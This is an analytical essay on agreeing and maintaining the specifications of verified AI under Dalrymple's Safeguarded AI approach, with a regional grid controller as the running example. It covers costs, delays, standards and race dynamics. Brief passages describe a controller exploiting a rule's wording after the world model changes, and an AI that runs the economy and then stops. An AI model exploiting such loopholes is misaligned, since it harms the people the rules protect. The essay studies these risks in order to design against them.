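Suppose the operator, the households and the hospitals sign, and the controller goes into service. Two years later, the region's electric cars become able to feed power back into the grid. The world model treats a parked car as a load that the controller can switch on and off, so the modellers have to add the concept of a car that can also supply power. Every desideratum that mentions cars must then be reviewed.

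This is the "rebase" the proposal provides for. In Git, the version-control program Kolly and Segerie use as a comparison, a rebase takes a programmer's changes to an old version and reapplies them, one at a time, to the newest version. Git stops when a change touches lines someone else has since rewritten, and the programmer decides what the combined text should be.

Git would carry over most of the grid's desiderata without stopping, which is convenient but not always safe, because it compares text and not meaning. Households might have asked that any car plugged in by 10 p.m. be at least 80 per cent charged by 7 a.m. The new model doesn't require any change to this wording, but the controller can now drain the car at midnight and refill it before seven, so an owner who has to drive to hospital at 2 a.m. could find it empty. The rule doesn't forbid this because it couldn't happen under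 the old model.

Software could look for such cases by searching for behaviour that satisfies the old wording and is possible only in the new model. Somebody would then have to show the results to car owners. Dalrymple wanted tools that break a model into patches small enough for one expert in the relevant field to understand fully. That would keep the engineers' review cheap, but an expert on batteries may not think of the drive to hospital.

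The baseline also goes out of date. The hospitals' limit compares the controller with current operation, but after five years many of the people who ran the grid by hand will have left. If the modellers update the baseline to what the remaining staff could manage, it gets worse, and the controller can do more harm without breaking the limit. The hospitals would be wise to insist on a fixed historical baseline or an additional, absolute limit.

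No verified deployment has been in service, so ordinary software is the best guide to how often specifications change. Capers Jones, who collected data on software projects for decades, estimated that requirements usually grow by about 1 to 2 per cent a month while a system is being built. At that rate, a specification with 100 rules would gain between 13 and 27 in a year. A running grid probably changes more slowly than a half-built program, but Jones's figure leaves out rules that people rewrite without lengthening. If each party checks 20 cases per new rule at two minutes a case, it would spend 9 to 18 hours a year on checking. That burden is modest, provided that each change doesn't lead the parties to renegotiate the whole specification.

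### Deciding which changes need fresh consent

If every change needed everyone's approval, any party could use a trivial correction to demand better terms, but if no change did, the operator's engineers could gradually rewrite the agreement.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lets a provider keep selling a high-risk AI system without meeting the new legal duties if the same model was on the market before those duties start. After any significant change to the design, the provider has to comply in full, including a formal assessment. People can argue about which changes are significant. The rule also wouldn't cover the electric cars, because in that case the world changed before the design of the controller did.

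A formal specification allows a sharper test. A proof checker can confirm that the new version permits nothing that the old one forbade, in which case no party has lost a protection. A tighter rule can still cost somebody money, so the bargaining solver should also recalculate each party's gain. The grid's managers could then use rules like these:

| Change | Example | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
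| The same policies remain permitted | Renaming a substation | Nobody, but the operator publishes the change |
| A word needs a new meaning | Whether a house running on its own battery has lost supply | The party whose desideratum uses the word |
| A party loses a protection or some of its gain | Less reserve for hospitals | That party, followed by a vote |
| The change affects people who had no seat | Car owners whose batteries now supply the grid | The new party and all the existing ones |

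Small changes can add up. If the managers may raise the hospitals' risk by up to 5 per cent without asking, 15 increases of the full 5 per cent will double it. The managers should therefore compare each new version with the last one the hospitals approved, which may be several versions old.

Delay usually costs less for an update than for the first agreement, because the controller keeps running while the parties negotiate. If using the cars' batteries would add £10 million a year, a six-month argument about them costs the region £5 million, whereas six months without any controller costs £100 million. The exception is when someone discovers that the world model is wrong, because the proof may then no longer apply to the real grid. The operator might have to switch the controller off, at a cost of £550,000 a day, unless the parties have already agreed on a more cautious fallback mode.

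### A short list of harms to avoid

All this would be easier if the parties had to agree on only a few things, and if those things were the same everywhere. Dalrymple proposed something like this in the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions). Take a history of the world as the model describes it, meaning a finite sequence of states and actions. The hypothesis is that people can find a set of understandable features f₁, f₂, … fₖ of such histories, each measuring some kind of harm, such that:

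- if every fᵢ is near 0, humanity very probably survives
- existing science allows a policy that keeps every fᵢ near 0 with high probability

Dalrymple points out that you don't need to understand music to know that your ears are safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels. He hoped to define most harms similarly, as violations of a boundary around a person or another entity. Mathematically, the boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which everything outside has to act on what is inside. Such rules would cover violence and pandemics, but not cancer, which grows inside the boundary.

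*Safety First*, a collection of Dalrymple's statements, quotes his plan to specify the absence of a catastrophe and "maybe a handful of bounded constructive tasks", such as supplying clean water. A reader commented that a manual on how not to kill an orangutan in a zoo would probably run to a few hundred pages at most, and would overlap a lot with the manuals for other primates, including humans. This is a good argument for reusing specifications, because what kills people varies much less from region to region than what they want.

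Some people doubt that any such list could be complete. In the discussion *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, one participant pointed out that a surgeon crosses a patient's boundary to help, and that an AI could do great harm without crossing any boundary, by running the whole economy until people forgot how to and then stopping. Another participant replied that the patient consents to surgery, and that an AI that breaks a promise of support is stealing from those who relied on it. Both replies are reasonable, but they lengthen the list, which now needs formal definitions of consent and promise. The grid has a milder version of the second problem. When the controller's permission expires, somebody must still know how to balance supply and demand without it, so the specification should require the operator to keep trained staff.

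How long the list has to last also matters. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple was optimistic about finding desiderata that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until something better was available. They thought relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it settles little of the grid dispute. Policies A, B and C would all avoid a catastrophe, but they differ in who is cold, who pays and how much reserve the hospitals get. Similarly, a limit of 80 decibels protects everyone's hearing at a party, but the guests still have to agree on the music. The original plan has the same difficulty. Kolly and Segerie expected the desiderata to conflict most of the time, which would make bargaining necessary, and some desiderata would describe the task itself rather than a harm to avoid. The more commercially useful a system is, the more of its specification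 is likely to describe the task.

### Limits that somebody has already agreed

Existing law is the most obvious source of ready-made rules. Dalrymple's programme funded a project on law-following AI, led by Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI. A legislature has already debated the rules and has authority over the people who opposed them. It also pays to update the law, although somebody still has to rewrite the formal specification and repeat the proof after each change.

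Some laws can be translated for a proof checker almost as written. British regulations have for decades required electricity companies to keep the supply to most homes between about 216 and 253 volts, a rule that fits in one line of temporal logic. The same regulations tell companies to prevent interruptions "so far as is reasonably practicable". Judges can apply that phrase, but a solver can't use it until somebody decides how much money it is reasonable to spend on preventing a power cut, and the households and the hospitals disagree about that.

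Technical standards often leave the same gap. *AI Risk Management*, a page from the German standards body DIN, describes a draft European standard that requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Such a standard could save the grid's managers some time by giving them a list of questions to answer. The provider would still be responsible for choosing the acceptable level, and the hospitals would still have to negotiate if they wanted a say in it.

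The societal risk curves that Dalrymple hoped to adapt for AI do contain numbers. Let F(N) be the number of accidents a year that kill at least N people. A typical limit has the form

F(N) ≤ C / N^α

where C sets the overall strictness and α shows how much people dread large disasters. If α is 1, accidents that kill at least 100 people may happen a tenth as often as those that kill at least 10. If α is 2, they may happen only a hundredth as often.

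Published limits differ widely. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability is above one in 5,000 a year. A Dutch guideline for hazardous plants, with α equal to 2 and C equal to 0.001, sets the limit for the same kind of accident at one in 2.5 million a year. The two aren't strictly comparable, since the British figure is the most risk the regulator would accept and the Dutch one is closer to a target. Even so, the 500-fold gap means the grid's managers can't simply look up a limit.

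The curves also don't cover cold homes or high bills. Ventilator patients who die at home usually die one at a time, and the curve permits accidents that kill one person more often than any others. Each site also needs its own share of the limit, because if ten regional controllers each use up a national allowance, the country can have ten times as many accidents as the curve permits. Similarly, if 100 independent regions each just meet the hospitals' limit of one in 10,000 a year, the chance that the harm happens somewhere is nearly 1 per cent a year.

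### How long Europe's AI standards have taken

The European Union has tried to negotiate a single set of requirements for all providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Its AI Act imposes duties on these providers, and harmonised standards turn the duties into technical requirements. A provider that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the law.

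Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A presentation from the committee's secretariat, the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), gives the timetable. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The Commission issued a new request in the second quarter of 2025 with a deadline of August 2026, the month companies were supposed to start complying.

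The secretariat explained that the standards are technically complex and the first of their kind. Consensus takes time when participants come from more than 20 countries and include businesses, researchers, consumers and campaign groups. Many of the experts had never drafted a standard. Adam Leon Smith made similar points in a newsletter and noted that earlier harmonised standards had been late too, so this committee may not have been unusually slow.

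In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up standards development, which they announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A draft that passes its public enquiry can now skip the final vote, and some comments are deferred to the next version. This saves months, but people with objections may have to accept the first version in the meantime.

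CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, on quality management, at the end of July 2026, about 15 months after the original deadline. It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The risk-management standard, which matters more for a grid, is further behind. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that it entered public enquiry in May 2026 instead of February 2025. Publication is planned for 30 March 2027, nearly four years after the Commission's request, and the draft still lets each provider decide what level of risk is acceptable.

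EU lawmakers cited the late standards as one reason for postponing the duties. The start moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies could keep deploying their systems in the meantime, so the public lost some protection but kept the benefits. A verified system can't start without an agreed specification, so a late specification would delay the benefits without reducing protection. If ten grids like the one in the example had been waiting for the first standard, its 15-month delay would have cost them £2.5 billion.

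Negotiating centrally hasn't ended arguments about who takes part, either. A complainant to the European Ombudsman had questioned the Commission about the committee's transparency rules and its range of experts. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

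### Spreading the cost over many deployments

If several regions share part of a specification, the cost for each is:

cost per deployment = shared cost ÷ number of deployments + local cost

Suppose agreeing the shared part costs £5 million. This part might include the definition of a power cut, the legal limits and a library of test scenarios. Each region then spends another £500,000 consulting its households and bargaining over its reserve. Delay can go into the same formula. Suppose the shared work takes a year, which costs a region that is ready to start £200 million, and the local work takes three months, which costs it £50 million.

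| Deployments | Spending per region | Delay per region, if only the first is ready during the shared work | Delay per region, if all are ready at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £5.5 million | £250 million | £250 million |
| 10 | £1 million | £70 million | £250 million |
| 100 | £550,000 | £52 million | £250 million |

Spending per region falls quickly at first as more regions share the specification, then levels off because each region's local cost stays the same. Expanding from 10 regions to 100 saves each region £450,000, which is less than the controller's benefit in one day. Cutting the local work from three months to two would save nearly £17 million.

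Sharing the work reduces the average delay only if the regions become ready at different times. When the first region finishes, the others can reuse its specification while their new meters are being installed. If all of them are ready at the start, they all wait for the full year, and a joint negotiation can easily take longer than a separate one. The first European standard took about 38 months from request to publication. If a joint negotiation took that long and local work added three months, the delay would cost each region about £680 million. A region that was ready would do much better to negotiate alone for 15 months.

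The shared cost may also grow with the number of regions, because each new region has hospitals and households that want a say. If each region adds £50,000 to the shared cost, the figure for 100 deployments rises from £550,000 to £600,000. Adding more regions can never bring it below £550,000.

Regions that reuse a specification also inherit its mistakes. If 100 grids used the definition of a power cut that ignores interruptions shorter than 15 seconds, all would have the same loophole. An error in a shared part of the world model could be worse, because it could invalidate every proof at once, and switching off all 100 controllers would cost about £55 million a day. A sensible precaution would be to run each new version in one region for a few weeks before the others adopt it, and to keep the previous version ready in case something goes wrong.

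## Adding up the bill for one deployment

Whether an agreement is worth its cost depends on its purpose, which Safeguarded AI has described in two ways. In 2024, verified AI was supposed to earn enough to persuade the world's AI developers to hold back from anything riskier. By 2026, the programme was looking for individual uses that are valuable in themselves.

### The 5 per cent threshold

Under the earlier plan, developers would use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the acute risk period was over. Dalrymple argued that they could rationally keep to this if the period lasted less than 15 years and verified systems earned more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's potential value during that time. Developers would temporarily give up as much as 95 per cent of that value, but the alternative is a race that might end in catastrophe.

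His model has two players, who each choose either a safe design or mainstream AI. A safe design keeps this share of AI's long-run value:

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

T is the number of years of restraint, α₀ is the share of value that verified systems earn during those years, and γ is what £1 a year from now is worth today. Dalrymple set γ at 1/1.0533, using the US interest rate at the time. The first term covers the years of restraint and the second covers everything afterwards. With ten years of restraint and verified systems earning 16.9 per cent of the value during them, α is about 66 per cent.

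Dalrymple also assumed that mainstream AI has a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophic accident, against 0.6 per cent for a safe design. A cautious player has only a 5 per cent chance of beating one who races, and losing to mainstream AI leaves the loser with a tenth of the prize. On a scale where 0 is an accident and 1 is winning the race with mainstream AI and no accident, a player can expect:

| Player's own choice | Other player chooses safe design | Other player chooses mainstream AI |
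|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does better by making the same choice as the other, so both can settle on caution or both on racing, and neither then gains by switching alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. With a smaller α, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off if both were cautious, but each gains by racing whatever the other does.

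With Dalrymple's figures, the switch comes when α falls to about 0.505. That allows a little over 14 years of restraint if verified systems earn 5 per cent, and 13 years if they earn nothing. Because the 5 per cent adds only about one year, stakeholder agreements that only reduce what verified systems earn would hardly affect the result. Delay matters much more. If a two-year negotiation extended the restraint from 13 years to 15, each player would gain by racing even if verified systems earned 5 per cent.

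The choice between racing and restraint also depends on the chance of an accident. Dalrymple chose 50 per cent to represent minimal confidence either way, not as a forecast. With ten years of restraint and 16.9 per cent, a player who puts the chance below about 34 per cent does better by racing. For a player who discounts the future at 1 per cent a year instead of 5.33, that threshold falls to about 9 per cent. A company in a hurry and a patient government could therefore agree that the risk is 20 per cent and still make opposite choices.

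### One use at a time

Ammann's 2026 thesis targets uses worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year "in mature deployment", about the same threshold that Dalrymple set in 2024. But the programme no longer relies on a global agreement to restrain everyone else, so a verified system has to be a better choice than whatever its users could have instead, which might be their present way of operating or an unverified AI system.

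"Mature deployment" may also mean many installations added together. If ten regional grids gain £200 million a year in total, each gains an average of only £20 million a year to offset the cost of its own negotiation. The running example uses the more favourable reading, in which one region gains the whole £200 million.

### A budget for the grid

The budget below covers the direct cost of reaching an agreement and keeping it up to date for five years. Every quantity in it is an assumption. Staff and representatives cost £1,000 a day, and a year has 220 working days of seven and a half hours.

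| Item | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to agree | 6 months | 2 years | 3 years |
| Interviews, at five staff hours each | 50 interviews: £33,000 | 100 interviews: £67,000 | 300 interviews: £200,000 |
| Household participants, at £15 an hour | 500 people for 2 hours: £15,000 | 1,500 people for 4 hours: £90,000 | 3,000 people for 8 hours: £360,000 |
| Half-time facilitators | 1 person: £55,000 | 2 people: £440,000 | 4 people: £1.32 million |
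| Formalising and checking | 57 days: £57,000 | 285 days: £285,000 | 1,140 days: £1.14 million |
| Representatives' negotiating time | 6 people, 2 days a month: £72,000 | 14 people, 2 days a month: £672,000 | 25 people, 4 days a month: £3.6 million |
| Updates for five years | 20 days a year: £100,000 | 100 days a year: £500,000 | 400 days a year: £2 million |
| Total | £330,000 | £2.1 million | £8.6 million |

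The times to agree span the range from past negotiations. The estimate assumes a hundred interviews, roughly the number HASH conducted in 2025 according to ARIA, and 14 representatives, the size of the Jordan River committee. The low figure for formalisation is what Tokeneer needed. The middle and high figures are five and twenty times that, because the grid has parties who disagree while Tokeneer had only one customer, but nobody has measured the right multiple.

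The budget leaves out the world model and the controller, which the region would have to pay for even if the operator wrote the specification alone. It includes pay for all the representatives' time. A tenants' group may not be able to take part without it, and if the group relied on volunteers, they would bear a cost that the budget didn't show.

In the middle case, the whole process costs less than four days' worth of the controller's benefit, and in the high case it costs about 16 days' worth. AI tools can't save much of this, because interviews and formalisation together make up only 17 per cent of the middle-case cost.

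### The price of starting late

A benefit of B pounds a year that lasts indefinitely is worth B/r today, where r is the discount rate. If it starts T years late, it is worth (B/r)e^(−rT), so the delay loses the share

1 − e^(−rT)

At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the grid controller is worth £4 billion. A one-year delay loses 4.9 per cent of that, or £195 million, and a two-year delay loses £381 million. The choice of discount rate makes little difference, since a one-year delay costs £199 million at 1 per cent and £190 million at 10 per cent.

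How long the controller stays useful matters far more. If it will be obsolete three years from now, a one-year delay still costs about £195 million, but that is a third of everything the controller could have earned, or 35 per cent with discounting. A two-year delay loses about two-thirds, and a three-year delay loses all of it.

This assumes that the controller becomes obsolete on a fixed date. If it would instead run for three years whenever it started, perhaps because it wears out with its hardware, a year's delay only postpones the benefit and costs about £27 million. A fixed date is usually more realistic for AI, because the arrival of a better controller probably won't depend on how long the grid's parties spend on this one.

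Drug companies have estimated the cost of delay for decades, and their experience suggests that the figure for a deployment's benefit may be too high. The industry long assumed that each day of delay cost $4 million to $5 million in lost sales, a 1993 figure calculated by dividing a typical blockbuster's annual sales by 365. Smith, DiMasi and Getz (2025), in *Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development*, examined 645 drugs launched since 2000 and put the loss at about $800,000 a day. That is still about 20 times the daily cost of running a clinical trial, which is about $40,000, but the old figure was at least five times too high.

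Even the new figure counts sales, which are not the same as profits or benefits to patients, since some patients would have taken a rival drug instead. Anyone who claims that a grid controller is worth £200 million a year should likewise say how they measured that value and who receives it. If the true benefit were £40 million, the delay would cost a fifth as much, but the middle budget would still equal only 19 days of benefit.

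Only delay on the critical path counts. If reaching agreement takes N months, and other necessary work takes W months and can go on alongside it, then

delay = the larger of 0 and N − W

The table below applies the formula to the grid, first with 18 months of meter installation and then with everything else ready.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay with 18 months of other work | £0 | £99 million | £289 million |
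| Cost of delay with no other work | £99 million | £381 million | £557 million |

The first row is slightly optimistic because the developers can't finish training and proving the controller until they have the specification. If finishing takes another three months, the middle case's delay grows from six months to nine and costs £147 million. Even without those three months, the delay costs nearly 50 times as much as the process.

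For small uses, the direct cost can be a bigger problem than the delay. Suppose a hospital scheduling system is worth £500,000 a year. A £2 million process would take four years to repay, or about four and a half with discounting, so the hospital would not recover the full cost if the system became obsolete in three years. A six-month delay would cost less than £250,000. At these figures, the direct cost exceeds the cost of delay for any use worth less than about £4 million a year. The hospital could still afford the low budget of £330,000, which the system would repay in eight months.

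### What consultation might save

Consultation has costs, but it can also prevent expensive mistakes. The most detailed estimates of how much it saves come from clinical trials.

Levitan, Getz and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Financial Value of Patient Engagement*, modelled how consulting patients affects the expected net present value of a typical cancer drug. This is the discounted value of the project's future income minus its costs, weighted by its chance of success. In their model, consulting patients avoids one amendment to the trial's plan and improves enrolment, adherence to treatment and retention. Doing so before phase 2, when the drug has its first substantial tests in patients, raises the project's expected value by $35 million, and doing so before the larger phase 3 trials raises it by $75 million. They reported that the gain could exceed 500 times a $100,000 investment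 in engagement.

The $75 million looks odd because it is larger than the model's $65 million gain for a drug that reaches the market. Presumably, in the model, engagement also raises the chance of success, which would be a large effect for $100,000.

In Applied Clinical Trials' *Measuring Adoption and Value of Patient Engagement* (2017), Getz described a simpler version of the model, in which a project spends $50,000 to avoid a single amendment. An amendment adds 90 days on average and costs $141,000 directly in phase 2 or $535,000 in phase 3. Avoiding one raises the project's expected value by $4 million in phase 2 and $15 million in phase 3. The direct savings are less than 4 per cent of those gains, so nearly all the value comes from avoiding the 90-day delay.

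The model optimistically assumes that engagement always prevents an amendment. But engagement that costs only money doesn't have to work often. If preventing an amendment gains $4 million, a $50,000 patient panel breaks even if one panel in 80 prevents one. If the panel also delays the trial by 30 days, and an amendment would delay it by 90, the panel has to prevent an amendment at least a third of the time to avoid a net delay. Similarly, the grid's managers need little evidence to justify interviews that run alongside the modelling, but much more to justify interviews that hold up the rest of the work.

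*Assessing the Financial Value of Decentralized Clinical Trials* used a similar model to estimate the value of collecting trial data remotely. The great majority of the gain again came from shorter trials. Savings from fewer amendments alone would not have covered the cost of the remote methods.

Measured results are more modest than modelled ones. *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention* (Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 26 studies. In the randomised ones, involving patients or the public raised the odds that somebody would enrol by 16 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 34 per cent. If 30 per cent of invited people would enrol without involvement, about 33 per cent would enrol with it, and a year of recruitment would finish about five weeks early. There were too few studies to say whether involvement improved retention, and its cost-effectiveness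 was unknown.

Involving people who had lived with the condition under study tripled the odds of enrolment, while involving others made almost no difference. The comparison was exploratory, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, it gives the grid's managers a reason to spend their next £10,000 on finding ventilator patients before enlarging a general panel.

Companies' own records don't settle the question. Applied Clinical Trials describes a project that collected 121 examples of patient-centred initiatives from drug companies and contractors, with 260 quantitative measures of their effects. The project could not calculate an average effect because the companies had defined their measures differently. In *Exploring Vocabularies of Motive to Optimise Patient Engagement for Drug Development*, an employee of one company calls the return on investment "super difficult to quantify". *Advancing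 the Science of Patient Input in Drug Research and Development* (Metcalf, Osei-Anto and colleagues, 2026) still lists a lack of metrics for the value of patient input among the barriers to using it. Papers such as *Authentic content as an effective mechanism for embedding patient voices* nevertheless continue to cite the modelled estimates in the millions.

The trial evidence suggests that consultation probably helps a little and occasionally a lot, but it doesn't justify putting a 500-fold return in the grid's budget. Crocker and colleagues also mention a moral argument that doesn't depend on the return, which is that people affected by research should have a say in it.

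For the grid, the possible savings are on rework, lawsuits and refusal. With 18 months of other work, the middle case costs £101 million in total. A year of rework would cost £195 million, so if preventing rework were the only benefit, the agreement would have to reduce the chance of it by 52 percentage points, which is a large reduction. The managers can't count on fewer lawsuits either, since opponents challenged half of the EPA's negotiated rules in court.

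Refusal is a stronger reason because its cost recurs. An agreement that kept half the households from opting out of flexible charging would raise the annual benefit by 18 per cent, from £170 million to £200 million. Nobody knows how many households an agreement would keep, but a trial in a few towns could give the managers an estimate.

### If rivals do not wait

One objection is that while one organisation consults, its rivals will deploy unverified systems and take the market. Dalrymple's model largely supports this objection. In its payoff table, the only cautious player gets 0.08, compared with 0.28 for joining the race.

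In an ordinary market, permanently losing customers can easily cost more than the delay. If a logistics company permanently loses a tenth of its business during a year of consultation, the loss is about twice the 4.9 per cent that the delay costs. A government should count much less of this loss than the company does, because the customers who left may be served just as well by the rival, unless the rival's system is less safe.

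A regional grid has one operator, so no competitor can take its customers by deploying a balancing system first. Dalrymple also looked for applications like this one, where AI's unreliability already prevents its use. Waiting doesn't put an operator behind its rivals if they can't deploy an unverified system either. However, this protection will weaken if system operators come to trust unverified AI because it has worked well elsewhere.

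Another reply is that rivals may be willing to wait if they expect everyone else to. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* draws a similar distinction between building nuclear weapons and using them. Building them can be a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that builds alone can gain at its rival's expense. But when both sides can destroy each other, using them is closer to a stag hunt, in which each side does best to hold back as long as the other does. This is a good reason to try for an agreement, but it gives little reassurance to a company whose rivals have already started racing.

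Governments could change the incentives without a global agreement. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends that the United States require insurance for certain uses of AI and adopt strict liability for some AI harms, so that victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. It also suggests considering lighter rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer.

Suppose an operator keeps £20 million of the £200 million annual benefit, and so gains £20 million by starting a year early. In that year, an unverified controller adds a 3 per cent chance of a blackout that does £1 billion of damage. If the operator has to pay for all the damage, its expected bill is £30 million, which is more than it gains by starting early. If the law caps its liability at £100 million, the expected bill is only £3 million, and it will probably start early. Liability also works poorly for the worst disasters,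 because they can bankrupt the company before it has paid for all the damage.

### Which assumption changes the verdict

An agreed controller is nearly always better financially than leaving the grid as it is. In the high case with no other work to wait for, the controller is still worth about £3.4 billion after all costs if its benefit lasts. The region loses money only if the controller is obsolete by the time everybody has signed.

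The closer contest is with a controller that starts sooner under a specification the operator wrote alone. To make up for its late start, the agreed controller has to produce a larger benefit each year. At a 5 per cent discount rate, and leaving out the direct costs, the increase it needs is:

| Useful life if started now | Six-month delay | One-year delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 22% | 54% | 216% |
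| 10 years | 7% | 14% | 32% |
| Indefinite | 3% | 5% | 11% |

The 18 per cent gain from retaining households would justify a one-year delay if the controller has a useful life of ten years, but not if it has three. If the controller lasted indefinitely, the gain would justify a two-year delay. Doubling the middle budget would hardly change any of these figures.

The same comparison applies to the risk that the region abandons the controller, as Boston abandoned its timetable. A one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces that risk by at least 5 percentage points when the controller has an indefinite life, or 35 points when it has three years left. An operator who has just watched a neighbouring region switch off its controller after protests might believe that a delay would achieve a 35-point reduction, but most would need persuading.

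Whether the agreement is worthwhile therefore depends mainly on how long it delays deployment and how long whatever it improves stays in use, which may be longer than the life of the first controller. If a better controller replaces the first after three years but can work to the same specification, the region goes through the original delay only once and keeps the improvement with each successor. In that case, the bottom row of the table is a better guide than the top one. Before the managers reject a year of negotiation as too slow for a three-year product, they should ask the developers how much of the specification the next controller could use.
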